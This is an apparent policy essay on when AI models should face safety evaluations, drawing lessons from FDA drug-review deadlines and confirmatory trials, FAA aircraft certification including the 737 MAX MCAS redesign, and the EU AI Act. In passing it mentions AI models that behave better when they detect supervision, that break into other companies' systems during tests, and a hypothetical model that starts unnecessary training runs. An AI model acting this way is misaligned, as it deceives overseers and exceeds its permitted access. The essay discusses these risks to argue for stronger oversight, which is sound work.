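The wait creates a problem that drug companies mostly avoid. On 30 January the example model has just finished pretraining, and the version that staff will use in March does not exist yet. The developer would have to either file results for a model it was about to change, or finish post-training first and start internal use a month late. A drug's manufacturing process and dosage form also change during trials, and the FDA doesn't expect final specifications until the end. But the active molecule stays the same, so an early toxicity study still applies to the drug that patients eventually take. By contrast, two versions of OpenAI's o3 behaved quite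 differently in the same alignment test.

An AI rule would therefore have to specify how much a model can change before its old evidence no longer applies. It could list the changes that need fresh review, as the rules for amending drug trials do with changes such as a higher dose or many more participants. For a model, the list might include further reinforcement learning, wider permissions or a large increase in users.

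Consent is a deeper problem for the analogy. Trial volunteers learn about the risks and agree to take them, and they are normally the ones hurt if the drug is harmful. Employees could similarly agree to work with an experimental model. But the dangers METR describes, such as stolen weights or a model acting against its developer's wishes, could hurt people who have never heard of the model. Those people would not have consented, and an ethics board set up to protect participants would not be there to protect them.

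That is a reason to require AI safety evaluations at least as early in development as drug law requires tests. It also casts doubt on copying drug law's exemption for laboratory work. A compound in a laboratory endangers few people outside it, whereas AI models have broken into other companies' systems during tests.

Giving a new model to five employees before 5,000 is a sensible way to catch ordinary faults, just as dosing one volunteer first would have been in the London trial. It offers much less protection against a model that recognises close supervision and behaves better under it. This is another difference from drugs, since a molecule cannot detect that it is in a trial.

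## What happened to drug testing when legal deadlines moved

Since 1992, US law has set deadlines for the FDA's drug reviews. More recently, it has also let the FDA require companies to start certain trials before a drug goes on sale instead of afterwards. The EU and the United States set different deadlines for planning studies in children.

Of these rules, only the one about when a trial starts directly affects when a test happens. A review deadline applies to the regulator, after the company has finished its main trials. A company can meet a planning date by producing a document on time, even if the study is then delayed for years.

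### Review deadlines and the dates of approvals

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. In return, the agency would finish nine in ten reviews by a deadline or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for standard ones. After another law in 1997, the standard deadline fell to 10 months.

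*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, it estimates how quickly the agency was approving the drugs still waiting for a decision. The table gives the results for standard drugs, as multiples of a common baseline.

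| Deadline for standard drugs | Approval rate in month 10 | Approval rate in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before 1993) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 12 months (1993–1997) | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| 10 months (after 1997) | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Approvals peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after the deadline moved to 10 months. Priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, followed a similar pattern. Their approval rate in month six was eight times the rate in month four, and by month eight it had fallen nearly twelvefold.

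This is good evidence that the deadlines caused the bunching. The extra reviewers can't easily explain why approvals jumped in the deadline month, or why the jump moved to a new month when the deadline did, though they might have made the FDA faster in general. The researchers also adjusted for staff numbers. The evidence is weaker for a fall in approvals just after the 10-month deadline, which was too small to be statistically significant.

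### Did the rush make drugs less safe?

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, linked approval just before a deadline to more safety problems once a drug was on sale. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes but stood by the conclusion, and said the FDA's own records also contained errors.

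Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Severe safety problems emerged for 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few mistakes in the records could change the result, which is one reason the argument over data errors mattered so much. If five of the 13 actually belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 10% and 7%.

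In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues looked at later safety problems in 337 of the drugs approved after deadlines began. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts. But the standard errors imply wide 95% confidence intervals for both ratios, about 1.2 to 9 for black-box warnings and roughly 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, which are rare.

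An obvious alternative explanation is that some drugs raise more difficult questions than others. These drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to be still waiting when the deadline approaches, and they might cause more problems later however long the FDA spent on them.

The researchers tried to address this by adjusting for the disease, the drug's priority status, its novelty and the company's experience, and by matching drugs approved near a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before deadlines existed. This comparison is particularly useful because both groups had waited about the same time. None of the checks produced a significant result in the opposite direction, although the estimates varied somewhat. Matching, however, can balance only recorded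 characteristics.

Haste might do harm even after a company has finished its trials, because reviewers also settle the dose and the warnings on the label, usually near the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff expressed concern about rushing this final work. Carpenter and colleagues found that the agency sent fewer drugs to its outside advisory committees once it had deadlines. They had weaker evidence that it was especially unlikely to send drugs approved close to a deadline, since that result was significant in only one of two models.

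Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, a group that included FDA officials, argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study had omitted obvious confounding factors and contained several clear errors. After correcting the data and adding those factors, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship.

Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues (*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, 2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 onwards. They found no link between the timing of review and later boxed warnings or withdrawals. The data included only 11 withdrawals and 30 new boxed warnings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

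They also suggested that reviewers may have been unable to see these problems in the data available before the drugs went on sale. If that is right, another month with the same file would not have helped. Carpenter argues that more time would have led to better advice and better labels. The two sides disagree about what extra review time can achieve, as well as about the statistics.

In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between the whole period before the 1992 law and the period after it. But this doesn't settle whether the deadlines affected safety, because the law also funded more reviewers. Better staffing could have improved most reviews while the deadlines made some worse, leaving the average about the same.

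The effect of the deadlines on the date of approval is well established. Their effect on safety is plausible but unproven.

### Bunching without a legal deadline

Drug approvals also bunch up before dates that have no legal force. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected approvals since 1980 from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if regulators had spread their decisions evenly over the year.

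The researchers knew of no regulator with a formal December target, and the FDA reports its output by a financial year that ends in September. US approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had this effect in countries that don't celebrate it. The researchers think officials were trying to finish pending work.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects, after adjustment for the disease and the year of approval. This estimate was only marginally significant in the United States but stronger in Europe. Cohen and colleagues also checked whether companies were timing weak applications to reach reviewers when they were busy. US drugs due for a December decision, based on their application dates, had no extra adverse effects; the excess appeared only in drugs the FDA actually approved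 that month.

That check makes it less likely that riskier applications explain the pattern, but adverse-event reports are a poor measure of safety. A popular drug gets more reports simply because more people take it, and many reactions go unreported. The US results held when the researchers controlled for each drug's market size.

Their estimate of extra deaths rests on several further assumptions. They assume 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the EU, about 1,200 reports per drug and a 20% excess, which gives about 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of US reports involve a death, so they estimate 1,400 extra deaths a year, and as many as 9,000 under other assumptions. But a report records only a suspicion that the drug was responsible. The researchers also couldn't count the patients who benefited from earlier approval, so they don't claim that faster review does harm overall.

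The December surge supports the earlier caution about clusters of AI tests before a launch, because people rush to finish work before all sorts of dates.

### Trials that a company could leave until after sale

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs that treat serious diseases. The programme lets the agency approve a drug that improves a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as tumour size, before anyone knows whether patients live longer or feel better. Companies must then run a confirmatory trial to find out. For most of the programme's history, companies could start that trial after they began selling the drug.

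Many companies took years after approval to finish their confirmatory trials. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* examined drugs for diseases other than cancer that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2018. Companies had met the requirement for 69 of the 86 confirmatory trials, and the median trial finished 39 months after approval. The FDA listed only four as delayed, but a list of current delays leaves out trials that finished late.

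One reason trials finish late is that they start late. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* notes that more than a year after approval, some companies had not enrolled a single patient or even settled on a trial plan. Delay can also make the trial harder to run. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* explains that recruitment can become difficult once patients can get the drug without joining a trial.

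Starting confirmatory trials earlier might shorten the time cancer drugs take to move from accelerated to full approval. According to FDA data in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*, this took an average of three years for drugs whose confirmatory trial was already running when they received accelerated approval, and 4.9 years for drugs whose trial started later.

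Part of this gap comes from when the trials start. Suppose two identical trials each last four years, but one starts a year before approval and the other a year after. The first finishes three years after approval and the second five, so patients in the second case spend two more years taking a drug whose benefit nobody has confirmed.

Some of the rest of the 1.9-year gap may reflect differences between the drugs themselves. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* followed 102 cancer uses that gained full approval and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their trials soonest. A company with a very promising drug may also be more willing to pay for a second trial before the first has led to approval. The gap is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much time a company would save if the law forced it to start earlier.

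In 2022, Congress let the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. The FDA can also set enrolment targets and a completion date (FDA Law Blog, *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough*, 2025). Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, went further, saying he would not grant accelerated approval without a trial under way, even to a drug that looked safe and effective (Citeline, *Accelerated Approval*).

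The first results after the change looked impressive. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* counted 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023, and ten of them had a confirmatory trial under way or complete. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease.

But the FDA's cancer data show that some companies were already starting early, and 11 drugs are too few to reveal a modest change. Suppose that three in four companies started in time before the law (an invented figure). If the law had changed nothing, at least ten out of 11 would still have started in time by chance about one time in five.

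The FDA had been pushing in the same direction for years. In its 2014 guidance, it said a company should have the trial under way by the time of approval, or at least have agreed a final plan with the agency. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* reports a median of 3.2 years to full approval overall, but only 2.3 years for drugs approved in the last decade. The lower figure is weak evidence of progress before Congress acted, because it covers only drugs that had already gained full approval by the end of 2021, and it will probably rise as slower trials finish.

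*Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, a 2026 conference poster, reports a median of 46 months for 1992–2014 and 34 months for 2015–2025. The later median may make companies look better than they are, for the same reason. The later period also begins seven years before the new law, so the law can't explain most of the improvement.

The FDA was still working out how to use its power in May 2026, when its guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) remained a draft. According to *Accelerated approval*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency wants to discuss a confirmatory trial's expected completion date before the company applies for accelerated approval. It intends to judge whether a trial is "underway" by the company's progress so far and its plans for finishing.

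The requirement can hold up a drug, and some early activity may not satisfy it. *Accelerated Approval and Confirmatory Trials*, from Premier Research, a firm that runs trials for drug companies, describes an application that the FDA turned down. The company had begun the part of its study that compared doses but had not enrolled anyone in the part that would confirm the benefit.

It is less clear how much sooner the rule produces evidence. Suppose the FDA is ready to approve a drug in January 2027, and the company plans to start a four-year confirmatory trial that July. Without the rule, patients would take the drug for four and a half years before the results arrived in July 2031. Under the rule, the company might start the trial in January and have results six months sooner. Or it might keep the July start and accept a later approval, in which case patients get the drug six months later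 and the results still arrive in July 2031. The wait between approval and results is four years in both cases.

Statistics that count from the date of approval can't distinguish these outcomes. A fair test of the 2022 law would compare when trials started and finished, counting from an earlier point such as the end of phase 2. It would also need a comparison group of drugs for which the FDA did not insist on an early start.

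The law's most valuable effect may be to give the FDA bargaining power before approval, while the company still needs something from it. After approval, the FDA has to take a drug away from patients and doctors who are using it. Among drugs that gained accelerated approval between 1992 and 2001 and later lost it, the median time to withdrawal was 10.4 years, and for the following decade it was 9.7 years. For drugs treating diseases other than cancer, trials failed to confirm a benefit in eight uses, and only one of those left the market for that reason, more than 11 years after approval.

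### Plans for studies in children

The EU and the United States both require companies to plan studies in children for many new drugs, but the plan is due earlier in the EU. Under EU law, companies should submit it by the time they complete the early adult studies of how the body absorbs and clears the drug, usually in phase 1. Under US law, the plan is due around the end of phase 2, which can be years later.

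Both the EU regulator and the FDA can agree to defer the studies themselves, and they have good reason to, since doctors may not want to give children a drug before they know it helps adults. But with a deferral, an earlier deadline for the plan may not lead to earlier tests. Suppose a company finishes phase 1 in 2027 and phase 2 in 2029. It would have to submit a plan to the EU two years before it had to submit one to the FDA. If both regulators let it wait for the adult results in 2031, children would enter a trial at the same time under either law.

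The EU also lets a company continue its adult trials past the date without an agreed paediatric plan. The company faces a serious obstacle only when it applies to sell the drug, because it must then show that it has done the agreed studies or has permission to skip or postpone them. A company that expects to change its product several times, or to abandon it, therefore has some reason to put off the paperwork until then. An early date also produces many plans for drugs that never reach the market, since nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, according to research that Cohen and colleagues cite.

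An early plan could still help by prompting a company to develop a liquid version of the drug for small children, or to book hospitals for a trial, before these tasks delay the programme. To find out, researchers would need to compare when the first child entered a trial and when the results arrived, rather than when the company filed its plan.

Comparing the EU and the United States directly could also hide the EU rule's effect, because large drug companies usually develop a product for both markets at once. If the rule leads a company to study children sooner, the FDA receives the data sooner too, so the comparison would show no difference even though the rule had worked. Comparing similar drugs developed before and after the rule took effect in 2007 would avoid that problem, though other changes in the industry could still affect the results. The difference in legal dates alone can't show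 that Europe gets children's data earlier.

### How far the drug evidence applies to AI

Suppose a regulator had 30 days to review the example model before its public release in July. Judging by the FDA's experience, the regulator would make many of its decisions close to day 30. Cutting the limit to 20 days would probably bring those decisions forward without making the developer test earlier. The law would have to move the date when the developer must hand over its results to change the developer's schedule.

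The effect would be different if outside evaluators had to run their own tests during those 30 days. The FDA mostly reads trials that companies have already completed, so a shorter review doesn't change the trials. An evaluator who gets ten fewer days with a model has to drop some tests. Even if critics of Carpenter's work are right that haste did no measurable harm to drug safety, that is little reassurance about cutting an AI evaluator's time.

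The experience with confirmatory trials supports requiring safety evaluations before release, while the developer still needs permission. This argument about bargaining power applies fairly well to AI, particularly once many businesses depend on a model. It is weaker for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can technically withdraw it in minutes. The problem of recruiting patients has no close counterpart in AI, because evaluators can still test a model after its public release.

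A rule that testing must be "under way" before staff start using the example model in March would need to define that term carefully, or the developer could run one quick automated test in February and leave the rest until June. The law could instead specify which tests must be complete and which version of the model they must cover. A duty to file a testing plan in January would be easier to meet and to enforce, but a developer could file an excellent plan and still not run the tests until June.

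Regulators would also need to measure the timing of tests from when staff start using the model, not just from its public release. Suppose staff start using the model in March, and the developer postpones the release from July to September and moves its tests from June to July. The tests would now happen two months before release instead of one, but staff would have used the model for a month longer before the results arrived.

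## Aircraft certification: permission to fly comes before permission to sell

The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption* bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It lets the FAA exempt foreign aircraft but makes no exception for the company that built the plane. The requirement goes back to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The FAA's operating rules, in eCFR's *Civil aircraft*, also require the aircraft to carry the certificate on board.

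The legal trigger is therefore flying the aircraft, not selling it. A manufacturer can sign contracts with airlines years before the FAA approves a design, but its test pilots cannot legally take off in the prototype until the FAA has issued a certificate for it. A company that built an aircraft only for its own use would also need a certificate.

### From the application to the first flight

eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* reproduces Part 21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 21), which governs the whole sequence. The company first applies for a type certificate, which approves a design rather than an individual aircraft. The application needs little more than a drawing of the aircraft from three sides and some preliminary data, so the company can file it long before it has anything to fly.

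The filing date generally fixes which safety rules the design must meet, which gives engineers a stable target. An airliner application lasts five years, unless the company shows at the start that it needs longer, so a slow programme can't keep old standards forever. Suppose a manufacturer applies in January 2027 and the FAA is not ready to approve the design until January 2034. The manufacturer must either apply again under the current rules, or extend the old application and meet the rules in force on a date no earlier than January 2029.

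A company that modifies an existing design can ask the FAA to amend the old certificate. It must show that the changed parts, and the parts they affect, meet current rules. Older rules can still apply to the rest of the aircraft, and to changed parts if meeting current rules would be impractical or add little safety.

The company and the FAA next agree on how the company will show compliance. Certification plans describe the tests and analyses the company will use. The two sides negotiate disputed or new issues through documents called issue papers, and the FAA must close all of them before it approves the design. If a design has an unusual feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

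Before the first test flight, the company needs an experimental airworthiness certificate. It tells the FAA the purpose of the flights, roughly how many there will be and where they will take place. The FAA can inspect the aircraft and ask for anything else it needs to protect the public. The company does not have to show that the design meets all the safety rules, since it needs the flights to find that out. The certificate limits the danger by restricting what the aircraft may do. A certificate for research lasts at most three years before renewal.

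The permitted purposes include research, certification tests and crew training. A manufacturer can also demonstrate the aircraft to customers, normally after at least 50 hours of flight. The manufacturer needs a fuller approval, as an airline does, to use a new aircraft for everyday business such as carrying company parts between factories.

### From test flights to service

The company can fly its prototype on its own for months or years, but many tests count towards approval only once it has a type inspection authorization. In this document, the FAA agrees to start official inspections and flights, often with FAA pilots on board.

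Under Part 21, the company must by then have shown that the structure meets the rules, finished the necessary ground tests and reported the results of its own flights. Once it has shown that an aircraft or part complies, it may not change it before presenting it to the FAA for testing, unless the FAA agrees. The official programme includes reliability flights, which must total at least 300 hours for an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine and 150 hours for most others. If the company's test pilot is unwilling to make a required flight, or a fault makes further flights too dangerous, the company must stop until it has fixed the problem.

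The FAA issues the type certificate when it finds that the design meets the rules and has no unsafe feature. It can accept a design that falls short of a rule if something else in the design provides equivalent protection. It can also issue a provisional type certificate, which allows limited operation while the official tests continue. For an airliner, a prototype must first have flown at least 100 hours, and the provisional certificate expires after 12 months.

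After a design is approved, the manufacturer normally needs a production certificate within six months, for which it must show that its factory can reliably build copies of the design. It flight-tests each aircraft it builds. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can enter service. If the aircraft comes from an approved production line, the FAA grants this certificate without further evidence, though it may inspect the aircraft first.

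The manufacturer still has duties after the aircraft enters service. The manufacturer must report certain failures, such as an engine failure or a fire caused by a defect, within 24 hours of establishing that one has occurred. It also needs approval for design changes and must provide supporting evidence for any major change.

Manufacturers would do much of this testing even if no law required it. A crash on the first flight could kill the crew and destroy a very expensive prototype, so they have a strong reason to test the wings on the ground first. The legal sequence probably has more effect on what they must document and whether outsiders check the evidence.

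### The 737 MAX: an early assessment and a late change

In June 2012, Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. Its engines were larger and in a different position, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

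In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and in March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes. In both crashes, a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Two investigations reconstructed how Boeing and the FAA had assessed the software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on internal emails and interviews. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA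 Missteps, House Says*. However, JATR reached similar conclusions about the timing of the safety analysis.

The original version of MCAS worked only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline passengers rarely experience, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing analysed what would happen if this version failed.

During flight tests, Boeing's pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the previous limit. According to JATR, the safety analysis covered Revision C of the software requirements, Boeing added the low-speed function in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E in March 2017. JATR found no documented safety analysis of any revision after C.

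Boeing did not repeat the analysis because it considered high speed the more critical case. It also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would correct the aircraft's balance after each.

This relied heavily on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would respond correctly within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought pilots could manage. If pilots took a little over nine seconds, the stabiliser would move the full 2.5 degrees. JATR could find no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer reaction times.

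In November 2012, more than three years before the redesign, a Boeing test pilot in the company's simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing repeatedly cited this result in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA, because no specific rule required it to.

Boeing also didn't revise its analysis of angle sensor failures when it added MCAS. It had studied what would happen if the sensor on one side failed completely while the other gave a false reading, and it already rated this as catastrophic. But MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single false reading was enough to set it off. A Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked about this in December 2015. Six months later, another employee with a similar question was told that MCAS would shut down immediately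 if the data were faulty, which did not happen in either crash.

### What the FAA knew about the change

In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. They did so because presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", according to the record of their meeting, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained.

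About three hours after the MCAS redesign was approved in 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The official agreed, unaware that the redesign had made MCAS more powerful. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

Boeing denies that it hid the redesign. It told the committee that it informed the FAA "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff had seen it operate during certification flights. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the wider range. JATR likewise says the FAA was not completely unaware of MCAS, but that the information was scattered among groups that didn't work together. Boeing never updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed function. The FAA received the hazard analysis only just before official flight tests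 began, which JATR considered "much too late" to influence the design.

The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. By November 2016 it had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans to a unit of Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. It kept approval of the two safety assessments most relevant to MCAS at first, but delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. The unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers.

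The redesign came almost a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, which left time to repeat the analysis, so an earlier legal trigger would not obviously have helped. The rule against changing an aircraft before FAA tests probably wouldn't have helped either, because it applies only after the company has shown compliance, and Boeing made this change during its own flight tests. The process lacked a reliable way to reopen an old safety analysis when the system it covered became more powerful.

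JATR believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. JATR had the benefit of hindsight after two crashes, but a Boeing employee had already noticed the main weakness, reliance on a single sensor. JATR also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed existing rules in treating the MAX as a modified 737. JATR's chair, Christopher Hart, warned that as aircraft become more complex, complying with every rule does not necessarily make them safe.

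After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors. The FAA asked an independent team of specialists to evaluate the redesigned software, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

### The 2022 deadline for crew alerts

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. One provision concerned the alerts pilots see when something goes wrong. Modern rules require a system that separates urgent warnings from less serious messages and helps the crew decide what to deal with first, but the FAA had excused the MAX from parts of those rules. According to JATR, Boeing had argued that a cockpit unlike the previous 737's might confuse pilots. That argument assumed MAX pilots would already have experience with the older model, but the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had none.

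After 27 December 2022, the new law barred the FAA from approving any airliner without a modern alerting system. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 already had their certificates, but the smaller MAX 7 and larger MAX 10 did not, and Boeing had designed both with the older alerts.

Normally the date of application determines which rules apply, but here the date of approval did, so a delay in certification could force Boeing to redesign a nearly finished cockpit. In July 2022, Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said the company might have to cancel the MAX 10. Supporters of an extension argued that pilots who switched between MAX models would be safer if every model had the same alerts. The union representing American Airlines pilots opposed an extension.

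The deadline passed with neither aircraft approved. Two days later, President Biden signed a spending bill that exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied before the 2020 law. In exchange, the MAX family had to get an additional source of data on the angle of the wing and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

The legal trigger for these improvements is the FAA's approval of the MAX 10. Boeing must include them in new aircraft from one year after that approval, and airlines must have them in existing MAX aircraft within three years of it. Each month that approval is delayed therefore gives airlines another month to fly the older models without them.

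The original deadline may not have produced much safety equipment. It didn't lead Boeing to install the modern alerting system, and although it gave Congress an occasion to require the two improvements, Boeing had already agreed with European regulators to develop the additional data source for the MAX 10. Without the deadline, airlines might have received much the same equipment, though perhaps with less certainty about when.

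The episode also shows a weakness of fixed deadlines. A company close to the deadline can benefit more from finishing before it, or from persuading legislators to move it, than from meeting the new standard. Legislators find it hard to refuse when refusing would mean losing a product that thousands of people have spent years developing.

### The 777X and the gate before official flight tests

The FAA was stricter with the 777X, a large new version of Boeing's 777. The aircraft first flew in January 2020. Boeing later asked for authorization to begin official flight tests, and in May 2021 the FAA refused.

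In its letter, the FAA said the design was not mature enough. Boeing had not supplied all the data the agency needed, including a preliminary safety assessment, and was still proposing changes to the flight-control electronics. The FAA also cited a December 2020 test flight in which the aircraft's nose moved without a command from the pilots. It wanted Boeing to find the cause and show that it had fixed the problem.

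Boeing could still fly the 777X under its experimental certificate, but those flights could not replace official test flights. On the MAX, the FAA had received the hazard analysis only as official testing was about to begin. For the 777X, the FAA would not begin official testing until it had enough evidence that the design was ready. This requirement is useful because it gives the manufacturer a commercial reason to finish its safety analysis early, while the design is still relatively easy to change.

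The FAA authorized the first phase of official tests in July 2024, more than three years after the refusal. A month later, Boeing grounded its test aircraft after finding damage to a part that connects the engine to the wing. Flights resumed in January 2025. In October 2025, Boeing postponed the first delivery to 2027, seven years later than originally planned.

The refusal explains only part of the delay, because the pandemic also reduced demand for large aircraft and Boeing had technical problems it would have had to fix anyway. No one can know whether the refusal prevented an accident, but it does show that a regulator has bargaining power before approval, even over a very large programme.

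### An operation trigger for the example model

Some proposals for AI regulation call for an agency like the FAA. To copy the FAA's trigger, a law would have to define what counts as flying for an AI model. Running the example model on an isolated computer resembles a ground test. The equivalent of a first flight might be the first time the model can act on real systems, for example by browsing the internet or changing code the company relies on. Suppose the developer plans to give it that access during tests in February.

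| Aviation gate | Equivalent for the example model | When it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental certificate | Permission for tests in which the model can reach real systems | February, before those tests |
| Provisional type certificate | Permission for limited work while official tests continue | March, if the law allows this option |
| Type certificate | Approval of a particular version and what it may do | March, before unrestricted work by staff |
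| Production and airworthiness certificates | Confirmation that the copies in use match the approved version | March for internal copies, May and July for those that serve outsiders |

The first gate is therefore in February, though it could come earlier if the developer's reinforcement learning lets the model reach outside systems. A rule triggered by release would not apply until May, and one modelled on the first human dose would probably apply from March. The earlier date matters because break-ins have already happened during tests. As with an aircraft, the developer would have to say in advance where the model could go and what would happen if it left that area.

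The example model would also need its main approval by March, because an experimental certificate doesn't cover ordinary business. The public release in July would need no new approval unless the developer changed the model or gave it new abilities to act. By keeping the model inside the company, the developer would avoid only the checks on copies for outsiders.

MCAS suggests that giving a system more authority should count as a change that requires another test. Suppose the developer finds in February that the model sometimes starts unnecessary training runs, but considers this harmless because an employee must approve each one. In April the developer removes the approval step to save time. A rule that covered only retraining would not require another test, because the weights are the same. But the model now has more authority, and the February conclusion depended on the approval step.

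Under Part 21, a change to an approved aircraft automatically counts as significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. AI developers could apply the same principle by listing the assumptions behind each test result, such as human approval or a lack of internet access, and repeating the test when one of them fails. This would take much less work than retesting everything after each small update, but it would still depend on somebody noticing that an assumption had failed, which Boeing did not do.

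An AI regulator would have far fewer settled standards to apply than the FAA. Engineers have agreed for decades on how to test the strength of a wing, and the FAA needs special conditions only for unusual features. Almost every important property of a frontier model would need them. A regulator could require an alignment evaluation by a set date, but there is no settled standard for what score the model should need to pass.

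Aviation also has measurable failure rates. For two-engine airliners that may fly up to three hours from an airport, Part 21 generally sets a maximum of 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours across the world fleet, or one per 50,000 engine-hours. Flight tests alone can't establish such a low rate. A two-engine aircraft that flies 300 hours without a shutdown accumulates 600 engine-hours. By the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of engine-hours), that gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below one per 200 engine-hours. Showing a rate below one per 50,000 would take about 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. Engineers therefore also rely on tests of individual parts, analysis and records from similar engines.

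Even in aviation, these numbers can rest on weak assumptions. Boeing had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure would occur no more than about once in ten million flight hours. It multiplied the system's chance of failing by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system's chance of failing had to be only as low as one in 10,000. JATR said this was not the standard method and that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

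An AI developer could run 150,000 test conversations far more cheaply than a manufacturer could run an engine for 150,000 hours. But the failure rate in those conversations would predict the rate in real use only if the tests resembled real use and the model behaved the same way in both. Developers can't yet rely on either condition, and they have no equivalent of testing an engine's parts separately to compensate.

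## European Union rules on testing before a model is placed on the market

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models take effect when a developer supplies the model to the market. One duty can arise earlier, during training or even before it. It is unclear whether using a model inside the company counts as supplying it.

### The trigger in the text of the Act

Article 3 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, defines placing on the market as first making an AI system or a general-purpose model available on the Union market. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service is defined separately as supplying an AI system for first use, either to a customer or for the company's own use in the Union.

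The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains in its answers to common questions that a model is only a component, and becomes a system when a developer adds other parts such as a user interface. Article 2 of the AI Act covers companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Read literally, this means the duties for models don't begin when a developer starts using its own model internally.

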